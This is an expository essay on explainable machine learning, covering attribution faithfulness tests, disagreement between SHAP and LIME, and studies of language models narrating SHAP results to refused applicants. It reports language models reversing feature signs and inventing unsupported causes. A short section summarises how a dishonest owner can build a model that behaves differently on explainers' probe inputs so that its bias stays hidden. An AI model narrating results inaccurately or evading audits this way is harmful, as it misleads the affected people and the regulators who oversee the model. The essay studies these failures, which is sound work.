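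An attribution with the wrong signs, such as one that counted the missing job in the applicant's favour, would also score 0.6. The test checks which features rank near the top and ignores the sizes and signs of their attribution values. If the applicant asks whether their savings counted against them, the answer depends on a sign that the test does not check.

### What the test rewards

The main objection to this test is that it favours attributions that predict the effect of its own small, random changes, so an attribution that is right about something else can score worse. The diabetes model in TalkToModel's user study consisted of boosted decision trees, whose prediction changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds. If a patient's glucose level were very high but far from any threshold, small noise would leave the prediction unchanged, and glucose would contribute nothing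 to the score. SHAP compares the patient with a wider population, so its ranking of glucose first could still be correct.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general form of this objection. If we explain a complex model with a simpler one, such as a linear formula, and it fits well near the case we care about, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model overall. A good score therefore applies to the kind of change the test used, and a different explanation might score best under another kind.

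The test also changes each feature independently, although real features are often correlated. If a dataset records both employment status and years in the current job, a random replacement can produce an unemployed person with seven years in their current job. The change in prediction then partly reflects how the model handles impossible applicants. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a general problem with tests that remove or change features. One remedy, ROAR, removes the features ranked most important from the data, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. But this tests the retrained model, and the applicant wants an explanation of the one that refused them.

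TalkToModel's approach is still reasonable if users mainly want to know about small changes, and it is more principled than always using the same method out of habit. Nobody knows the true attributions, so any automatic choice of method needs a substitute to compare against. But "most faithful" only means the best of five candidates on one measure, and all five could be poor.

### Why attribution methods disagree

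Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all accepted that the attribution values would differ, since LIME and SHAP calculate different things. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

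The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a news classifier, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features when both used the same image regions. In 86% of responses to a separate survey about how to resolve such conflicts, people relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know what to do.

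Disagreement between methods is serious if they are all trying to measure the same thing. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions between features and how they handle features that depend on each other. Methods can legitimately differ in both choices.

Their example of the first is a model containing the term 3X₁X₂, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both are 1, a method that keeps only X₁ and averages over X₂ gives X₁ an effect of 0, because the positive and negative cases cancel out. A method that removes only X₁ gives it an effect of 3. SHAP divides the interaction between the two features and gives X₁ a value of 1.5.

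Herbinger and colleagues solve this by splitting the data into regions where the methods agree. In the loan model, we could compare the refused applicant only with other people who have savings. Their average score is 0.6 and only the job varies among them, so all three methods attribute −0.30 to the missing job. A conversational explainer could make the same comparison with a filter.

The second choice can be more worrying for the applicant. Suppose the lender's data also includes a postcode, which the loan formula ignores. Everyone without a job lives in one postcode and everyone with a job lives in another. SHAP's two ways of filling in unknown features then no longer give the same result.

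| Feature | Filling in from all applicants | Filling in from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Job | −0.275 | −0.133 |
| Savings | +0.075 | +0.067 |
| Postcode | 0 | −0.133 |

The first version describes how the formula uses each feature, so the postcode gets zero. The second describes what each feature reveals about the likely score, and the postcode reveals exactly as much as the job does, so the two share the credit. An applicant who asks "Did my postcode count against me?" could get either answer. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on how we define the value of a set of features.

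Even data preparation can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the classifier fixed but sorted one feature, age, into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases the KernelSHAP attribution changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs of the same analysis, so a user who repeats a LIME analysis may get noticeably different numbers.

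Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between methods tells us about the model only if the methods share the same definitions. Otherwise it reflects the definitions. A conflict is therefore not always an error, but this defends conflicting explanations only if users know which definition they are getting. TalkToModel scores attributions one case at a time, so it could choose LIME for one applicant and SHAP for the next, and the two applicants' replies would then report different measurements.

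### Different models with the same predictions

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models of different types that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of these pairs, the models' top three SHAP features differed by at least one.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, used a known formula to generate 10,000 credit scores from four features, then trained five types of model on them, all with low error. The SHAP value for recent credit inquiries should have been 37.5, but ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. The two least important features, whose true values were 24 and 25, swapped ranks in two of the five models. These differences are fairly small, but the formula was very simple.

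Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income are closely related in lending data, so retraining a lender's model with a different random seed may switch the main reason for a refusal from one to the other. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but equally important features then tie.

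Despite these results, SHAP may still describe any particular model accurately. One model refused the applicant, and an explanation of that model should be faithful to it even if another model would have based its decision on different factors. The results are a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about lending in general from one model's explanation.

### Importance and the effect of a change

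A positive attribution doesn't always mean that increasing the feature would raise the prediction, though people often read it that way. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the model is x₁ − x₂², the two features are independent, and the person has x₂ = 4. The SHAP value of x₂ is its contribution to the prediction, −16, minus its average contribution in the comparison population.

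If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in that population, its square averages 13, and the SHAP value is −16 + 13 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8 instead, the square averages 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The sign changes although the model and the person are the same. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ would lower the prediction.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is widespread. Their result covers methods with two properties:

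- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the comparison data.
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both. Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether a model's output rises or falls as some feature increases slightly. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer across all the models that rise, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all those that fall. The theorem states that

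specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The proof constructs a model from any chosen behaviour near the case, such as a steady rise, and any chosen attribution. It holds that behaviour fixed and changes the model further from the case until the comparison average produces the attribution. A model that rises near the case and one that falls there can therefore have the same SHAP value, so the user cannot tell from that value which kind of model they have.

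The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be fairly complicated, as a neural network can. It does not cover linear models, for which attribution methods generally recover the right behaviour, or the loan model with its two yes-or-no features. It is also a worst-case result, and attribution methods might work better on models trained on real data.

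Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to determine whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and another was to identify features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and simpler methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

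According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a local explanation such as the model's slope at one point doesn't help us infer its predictions elsewhere if the model could be any polynomial, because some polynomial will fit that slope and any set of predictions at other points. The slope is informative if we know that the model's slopes are limited in size and change smoothly. We therefore need to know something about the model before we can rely on the explanation.

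I don't think SHAP's mathematics can be faulted for not predicting changes, because it was designed to divide up a prediction. But an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs a method that does predict changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs, which is guaranteed to work if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that were sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

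This favours the simpler operations in a conversational explainer. Answering a question about one change takes only one run of the model. Checking every combination of many features soon becomes impractical, but most people only want to know about a few changes.

### Models that hide their bias

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner could make a discriminatory model look harmless to both methods. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered cases, which often look unlike real people. The owner can build a model that behaves differently on those cases, so the explanation describes behaviour that real applicants never encounter. LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP.

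An ordinary lender's model is unlikely to contain such a trick, and researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The result matters most when a regulator has to rely on a company's own model and explanation tools. Operations that report outputs can also help if they use real cases. If a model refuses women more often, the lender's records will still show a higher refusal rate for women, though not the reason for it. Changing an applicant's sex and predicting again is less reliable, because the altered applicant may also look artificial.

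*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that methods that only query a model cannot close this gap. It recommends inspecting the model's internals, using models that people can understand directly, or accepting that an outside audit cannot certify fairness.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a complex model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

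Even if two models make similar predictions, they may not use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Race mattered in the linear model, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

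Many developers accept complex models because they expect them to be more accurate. Slack and colleagues, for example, say in their introduction to TalkToModel that such models are often more flexible and accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data.

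Li also rejects the trade-off, but for a different reason. In Li's system, language models write explanations of patterns in the data and then use them to make predictions. This approach improved accuracy in three applications, which supports the idea that explanation can help prediction. But it does not show that we can explain an existing complex model faithfully, because Li defines a faithful explanation as one that captures the true relationships in the data.

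I find Rudin's case strong for new models that make important decisions from tabular data. It offers less to someone already turned down by an existing model, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Even with an interpretable model, the question "How important are savings?" has several correct answers, but readers can check each one against the formula.

### The same SHAP values in a conversation

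A conversational explainer that runs SHAP has the same limits as SHAP. With the same model, comparison data and settings, it calculates the same values as a dashboard that runs SHAP, apart from random variation in sampling. Asking in plain English may make those values easier to obtain, but cannot make them more faithful to the model. Any mistakes the explainer makes in describing the values would add to any errors in the values themselves.

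A chat reply can reveal less about the calculation than a dashboard does. A dashboard might label a chart "SHAP values", which lets an expert look up the definition, while a chat reply might just call a feature "highly important", as TalkToModel does in its sample conversation. That reply also gives a 95% confidence interval for the feature's average rank, from 2.685 to 3.035. Such an interval can reflect variation between patients, but it does not measure how much the rank would change under another definition of importance.

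Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone reporting an attribution should also report its assumptions. A conversational explainer could state the main ones in one sentence: "According to SHAP, your lack of a steady job lowered your score by 0.275 compared with the average applicant." It could then offer to rerun the model as if the applicant had a steady job.

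## Whether the wording preserves the result

After calculating an attribution, the system has to put the numbers into sentences. TalkToModel does this with templates, which are sentences that developers write in advance with blanks for the results. Newer systems often give the numbers to a language model, which writes a narrative, an explanation in flowing prose. Narratives are pleasant to read, but a language model can change a result while describing it.

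### Templates and narratives

Each TalkToModel operation has its own template, and the system joins templates when a question needs several operations. Slack and colleagues chose templates because a language model might invent information in the reply. They left generating replies with a language model to future work.

For the refused loan applicant, a template could have one blank for the feature, one for the number, and one for "raised" or "lowered". The software would fill in "raised" whenever the SHAP value was above zero. A developer could get that rule backwards, but then every reply would be wrong in the same way and a single test would reveal it. A language model generates the word anew for each reply, so it could still get the direction wrong after ten correct replies.

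Accurate wording can still be unclear. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives two descriptions of the same SHAP values for a loan applicant. One reports a prediction of good credit risk, then lists the credit amount as the most important feature, with "a SHAP contribution of +0.13". Positive values in this example push towards bad credit risk, so the amount counted against the applicant, but many readers would conclude that it helped. The other description, a narrative, explains the amount's effect in ordinary words.

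Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study of a template-based explainer and had a GPT model answer the same questions using the same information. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5. Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful, but the ratings for factual correctness were different.

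| Raters | Answers rated | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | All | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Experts | SHAP only | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Laypeople | All | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Laypeople | SHAP only | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Neither difference among the laypeople was statistically significant, and they preferred the language model's answers even for SHAP. The SHAP answers probably did badly because the language model sometimes reverted to the usual chart convention, although the prompt explained that the original system had flipped the axis so that positive bars meant a good outcome.

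The study included only five SHAP answers, and a technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some participants. The experts also agreed very little about factual correctness. The scores are therefore rough, and comparing the prose directly with the numbers is more reliable.

### Scoring a narrative against its table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, automated this comparison. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and lists what it states about each feature. Ordinary code then checks the list against the SHAP table and the person's data. This gives three scores, each calculated as

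accuracy = correct statements / statements the extractor found

Suppose a language model writes to the loan applicant: "The main reason was your lack of a steady job. Your limited savings also counted against you." The SHAP values are −0.275 for the job and +0.075 for savings.

| Score | What it checks | Result for this narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Value accuracy | Are the person's details correct? | 2 of 2: no job, some savings |
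| Rank accuracy | Are the features in the right order of importance? | 2 of 2: job first, then savings |
| Sign accuracy | Did each feature push the prediction in the stated direction? | 1 of 2: savings actually raised the score |

The word "limited" is also an addition, since the data show only that the applicant has savings. The word makes the false statement sound reasonable. An applicant who believed the statement might spend a year saving more, although no amount of savings would get this lender's approval without a job.

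The formula doesn't count anything the narrative leaves out. If the language model had not mentioned savings, sign accuracy would have been 1 of 1. Researchers therefore need to measure completeness separately. In rank accuracy, swapping two features counts as two errors.

### How often language models reverse a result

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) applied these scores to people with unfavourable predictions. Their four datasets covered loan applicants in Germany, employees in Saudi Arabia, secondary-school students in Portugal and law students in the United States. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and selected 100 people who received such a prediction. They attached a hypothetical decision to each prediction. For example, an employee predicted to leave would lose a promotion.

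Five language models then wrote narratives addressed to each person, 2,000 in total. The prompt gave the three features with the largest SHAP values and explained what a positive or negative value meant. It also contained the person's details, typical values among people with a favourable prediction, the predicted probability, and the decision threshold. Each narrative had to explain the decision in at most 250 words, without quoting the SHAP values, and suggest what to do next.

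The extractor was a language model from a different company, and it had no access to the correct answers. The researchers checked its output for 100 narratives by hand and found it fully correct for 94. Only one of the six errors involved a sign, so extraction mistakes cannot explain the large differences below.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
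| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied most of the personal details correctly, but the two small ones often got the direction of a feature's influence wrong. The sign errors were systematic, and 86% of them presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. The small models made this mistake with 51–59% of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

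These percentages imply that roughly 40% of the features in the prompts were favourable. A program that labelled every feature unfavourable, without using the SHAP values, would therefore have had a sign accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4o mini's 71.2% is not far above that. The 60 narratives that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote by hand for similar data did much better, with a sign accuracy of about 97%.

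The German credit data had the lowest sign accuracy on average, largely because of three facts that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: having no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described any of them correctly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods" because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values.

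### Expectations that override the data

Van den Bulck and colleagues inspected the narratives and found two ways that plausible falsehoods arise. In one, the language model's general knowledge overrides the table. Among the Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

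This error affected women more than men, because 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. Sex itself did not cause the gap. There was a similar gap by age, and when the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy for those employees fell only from 34% to 32%. Hiding sex and age from the language model would therefore not have solved the problem.

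The gap of 33 percentage points comes from one small language model and one dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, mainly because they made so few errors.

In other cases, the language model invents a reason because the table contains none. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt pointed towards passing, but the school assigned remedial classes anyway. This can happen because SHAP explains a prediction relative to the average, while the decision also depends on the threshold. The school set its threshold at a 10% predicted risk of failing, so even students who were likely to pass could be assigned the classes.

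The loan model can produce the same situation. An applicant with both a job and savings scores 0.9, with SHAP values of +0.275 for the job and +0.125 for the savings. If the lender approved only scores of 0.95 or more, it would refuse this applicant even though both features raised the score. A correct narrative would be that the lender requires a very high score.

Mistral Large and Ministral 14B had the school's threshold in their prompts, but they often described strengths as weaknesses. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It wrote that Saudi employees with outside job offers had received few, then suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

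Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found an earlier indication of this tendency. They took the SHAP tables for 60 cases involving football teams, loan applicants and students, reversed the order of the top four features, and flipped every sign. A language model might, for example, have to explain why scoring goals reduced a team's chance of winning a man-of-the-match award.

The researchers scored the new narratives against the original tables. If the language models had followed the altered tables as closely as they had followed the originals, about 4% of signs would have matched the original tables. Between 15% and 31% matched, depending on the model, because the language models had changed many of the flipped signs back. They mostly kept the altered order of importance, perhaps because common sense is less of a guide to order. In the student data, the sign they most often changed back was the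 one for past failed classes.

The same four models got at least 96% of signs right with the unaltered tables. A developer who tests a narrative system only on ordinary cases may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do on surprising ones.

The experiment also shows that the models followed the table for most of the flipped signs. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, provides similar evidence. It compared narratives about a trained model and a randomly initialised one, using the same prompt template, and found little agreement between them. This shows that the language model was using the data and not just repeating general chemistry. But a narrative can change with the data and still get individual signs wrong.

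### Causes that are not in the table

A narrative can pass all three checks and still contain unsupported claims. Van den Bulck and colleagues print one by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scores 100% for value, sign and rank. It gives a German applicant's request for a 48-month loan as the main reason for the refusal, then adds that a low account balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments".

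The SHAP table shows that the balance raised the predicted risk. It contains nothing about concerns or repayments, and it doesn't show why the model learned to associate the balance with risk. The association might reflect people's ability to repay, or something else that was correlated with low balances in the training data.

According to the same narrative, the applicant's "most impactful step" would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally about 18 months. This advice is a prediction about a different application, on which nobody had run the model. Because SHAP values do not reliably predict the effect of a change, the advice could be wrong even though the table is correct. A conversational explainer could check the advice by setting the loan to 18 months and running the model again.

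Language models add causes partly because researchers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked the model to briefly suggest why each feature might have mattered. They call these suggestions "assumptions" and treat them separately from faithfulness, because nothing in the table can confirm or refute them. For example, one suggestion for why fouls lowered a team's chances was that football generally does not reward aggressive play.

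They tried to detect unreasonable assumptions using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. When they rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But when the language models explained the altered SHAP tables, perplexity did not rise consistently, and it fell for two of the four models. The models had probably found plausible-sounding reasons for false results, so a convincing reason is poor evidence that a result is right.

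Cedro and Martens encourage such additions. Their guidelines say that a narrative should "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms", and one of their scores improves as the text uses more phrases like "due to" and "as a result". They argue that a list of features leaves readers to work out how the facts are connected. That is a fair criticism, but counting causal phrases cannot show whether the stated causes are real.

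Their own example shows the risk. In the narrative, the model starts by "looking at" the credit amount, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. SHAP provides no such sequence, because it averages over every order in which the features could be added. The narrative's sequence makes the numbers easier to follow, but it isn't in the table.

Some invented causes involve features the model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues left students' health out of the trained model and stated this in the prompt. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health to 28% of students whose health was fair or worse, and in nearly half of its mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. Value accuracy does not detect this error, because the extractor would record a correct value if the student's health really was poor.

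People also make causal claims of this kind. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers contain statements such as "Feature i caused the prediction", which an attribution cannot support without strong extra assumptions. A narrative could give the same background honestly by separating it from the result: "Your lack of a steady job lowered your score. Lenders often worry about irregular income, but this calculation does not show why the model uses the feature."

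### Reducing the errors

Templates remain the safest way to report a number or a direction. Their main drawback is that people like them less, as Feustel and colleagues found. A developer could use templates for the sentences that contain results and a language model only for the text around them. That text would still need checking, since it could contradict the results or give a false cause.

A stronger language model removes most of the sign errors. But output from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 25 times as much as output from GPT-4o mini at the prices Van den Bulck and colleagues list. Some lenders may also prefer a small model they can run themselves, to avoid sending applicants' data to another company. Their applicants could then receive less accurate explanations.

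Even accurate models can leave more out of their narratives for some people than for others. In the law school data, 38% of non-white applicants received a narrative from Claude Sonnet 4.6 stating that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The statement was true, but it used up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives containing it mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, while the others mentioned 24%. Removing race and gender from the prompt mostly solved this problem, but it does not address sign errors.

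A third remedy is to check each narrative and have the language model rewrite it. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives from five datasets. An extractor listed the values, signs and ranks in each narrative. Ordinary code then compared them with the SHAP table and reported any errors to the language model revising the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives with at least one reported error fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two.

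That version of the system named the feature and the type of error but did not give the correction. This was enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could look up the right answer in the original prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 still had 14 faulty narratives after two rewrites, compared with 5 when the feedback stated exactly what to change.

He and Martens also added a language model that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank accuracy then fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, and 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors at the end. The added model had suggested grouping similar features together, which disturbed their order of importance, and had sometimes suggested reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

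The checker also made mistakes, often reporting errors where there were none, especially when a narrative described several features with words like "slightly" and "minor", which do not clearly rank them. When five language models voted on each narrative's meaning, the best version of the system ended with only one reported error.

These results probably overstate the improvement a little, because the system uses the same kind of check to revise the narratives and to score them. If the extractor misses an error, the language model does not fix it and the final count does not include it. He and Martens did not search for missed errors. They relied on an earlier test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which an extractor had flagged all 60 narratives based on scrambled tables. However, those narratives probably contained several errors each, and a single wrong sign may be easier to miss.

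This system also does not check causal explanations, because the extractor records only values, signs and ranks. An unsupported cause can reassure readers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that language models standing in for readers became more confident but no more accurate when given narratives.

### Faithful to the table or to the model

All the accuracy scores compare a narrative with a SHAP table and the data in the prompt, not with the trained model. Both Ichmoukhamedov et al. and He and Martens say that they assume the table is correct.

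When the reference is a person with no job and no savings, the refused applicant's SHAP values are zero for the job and +0.1 for savings. From that table, a language model could write, "Your savings raised your score, and your lack of a job made no difference." This matches the table, but the applicant was refused because they had no job. Checking the sentence against the table alone would not reveal that it is misleading.

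The experiment with altered tables shows the opposite case. Whenever a language model changed a flipped sign back, its explanation departed from the table in its prompt but came closer to the trained model's actual SHAP values. These corrections relied on common sense, which works only if the trained model has learned something sensible.

With the pneumonia model, a language model that "corrected" the surprising result about asthma would have hidden the problem from doctors.

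## What a reader may and may not infer

A reader can draw a false conclusion from an explanation even when the software has correctly parsed the question, calculated the answer and worded it. This usually happens when the reader takes the answer to one question as the answer to another. The questions an explanation can answer correctly depend on how the software calculated it, which readers can rarely see from a chart or a chat reply.

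### Which explanation answers which question

Someone who has been refused credit might ask any of the questions below. The answers largely follow *Explanation Navigator*, which asked people similar questions while they looked at three common kinds of explanation.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
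| What happens if this feature rises? | No | No | Yes |
| What should I change? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does this hold for other people? | No | No | No |

Each of the three explanations describes one person, so a reader can't use any of them to answer the last question. In the loan model, savings add 0.1 to the score of someone without a job and 0.3 to the score of someone with one. A reader who sees the explanation for one of these people can't infer the figure for the other.

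A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would change the decision, so it may leave out the feature that lowered the score most. Suppose an applicant scores 45 out of 100 and needs 50. Relative to the average applicant, late payments lowered this person's score by 20 points and a large overdraft lowered it by 6. Paying off part of the overdraft would add 5 points, so the counterfactual mentions only the overdraft.

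People can also mistake a steep ICE curve for a sign of importance. Suppose a model adds up points for each feature, with one point for every percentage point of bills paid on time. The curve for that feature is steep, but an applicant who pays the average share of bills on time gets an attribution of zero for it, because the attribution is measured relative to the average. A feature with a much flatter curve can contribute more to this person's score if their value is far from average.

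All nine people interviewed for the paper assumed that they could add the effects of changing several features, and the paper counts this as a supported reading. But the "yes" for ICE curves and advice covers such sums only if the features do not interact. For example, a loan applicant with neither a job nor savings scores 0.2. The curves show that a job would add 0.4 and savings 0.1, which suggests a score of 0.7 for someone who gets both, but the model would give 0.9.

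### The same attribution, opposite advice

A reader cannot infer from an attribution alone what to change. For example, two lenders might each use a model whose only input is the number of credit lines a person has, such as cards and overdrafts, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.5.

| Credit lines | Score at lender A | Score at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Some | 0.3 | 0.3 |
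| Many | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the three groups are equally common, the mean score at each lender is 1.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.367. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the mean. An applicant with some credit lines therefore has a SHAP value of 0.3 − 0.367 = −0.067 at either lender.

An applicant who takes the minus sign to mean "too few" will open more accounts. At lender B this doubles the score to 0.6, and the applicant gets the loan. At lender A it lowers the score to 0.2, and the applicant should have closed some accounts instead. The attribution is correct at both lenders, but it only means that people with some credit lines score slightly below average. The ICE curve is the relevant column of the table, so it shows whether opening or closing accounts would raise the score.

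### How people fill the gaps

To find out how people handle such questions, *Explanation Navigator* interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. They discussed a small neural network that used six features, such as the share of repayments made on time, to score applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, for an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31 out of 100. For each explanation, they answered the first four questions in the table at the start of this section and explained their reasoning.

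Readers generally understood what each explanation showed directly. When an explanation did not contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed. Instead, they inferred an answer from an assumption about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Its sign and size show what changing the feature would do | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change mattered most | 7 of 9 |
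| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Alex's position on the curve shows whether the feature helped or hurt | 6 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

One participant concluded from three features with negative attributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". At lender A, acting on that conclusion would have lowered the applicant's score by another 0.1.

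The paper calls these explanations "leaky", by analogy with leaky abstractions in programming. An abstraction spares programmers the details of how something works, and it leaks when they need those details after all. Whether an attribution chart leaks can depend on the reader's question. A reader can find the largest bar without knowing how SHAP works, but to see why the chart cannot predict the effect of a change, they need to know that it compares Alex with an average applicant.

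The interviewers next put all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions, but this did not reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to settle on one explanation they found intuitive and use it for every question. One participant had ranked the features using the ICE curves, thought the attribution chart agreed, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the attribution chart and relied on the curves alone.

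Finally, each participant chose one explanation and asked a conversational explainer about it. Like TalkToModel, this system chose and ran an analysis to suit each question, but its replies did not mention that the original explanation could not have answered the question. One participant read about attributions and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another noticed that a ranking for all applicants differed from Alex's and found this "very confusing".

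Nine interviews cannot show how common these mistakes are. Every participant also used the conversational explainer last, after answering the same questions twice, so their beliefs may have become harder to change. The wording of the questions could also have encouraged guesses, since "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the explanation contains an answer. The researchers addressed this last problem in a larger online study by letting people choose "cannot tell from this explanation".

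### Telling people what a chart cannot answer

For the online study, the researchers built the system the paper is named after. It draws on research into how people give up misconceptions. Correct information alone often fails to displace a false belief, but it works better when a text also identifies the belief and explains why it is wrong.

The system stores a description of each kind of explanation, covering its purpose, how the software calculates it, and which conclusions it cannot support. When a user asks a question, a language model compares it with the description of the chart on the screen. If the chart can answer the question, the system uses it to reply. Otherwise, the system explains why not and runs an analysis that can.

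For example, a user looking at an ICE curve might ask which feature mattered most. The system would reply that the curve covers only one feature, so it can't be used to compare features, and would then show an attribution chart with the answer.

The study's 316 participants saw either attributions or ICE curves for two sample applicants. Some had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. Others could also chat with a restricted version of the system that explained the chart's limits but offered no other analysis. The rest used the full system. Everyone then took a ten-question quiz about two new applicants, without the chat. Six of the questions could not be answered from the chart, so the correct answer to those was "cannot tell".

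| Chart | Help available | Correct on questions beyond the chart's scope | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Chart only | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Attribution | Limits explained | 49.7% | 61.5% |
| Attribution | Full system | 65.7% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves | Chart only | 16.4% | 40.1% |
| ICE curves | Limits explained | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| ICE curves | Full system | 60.6% | 72.0% |

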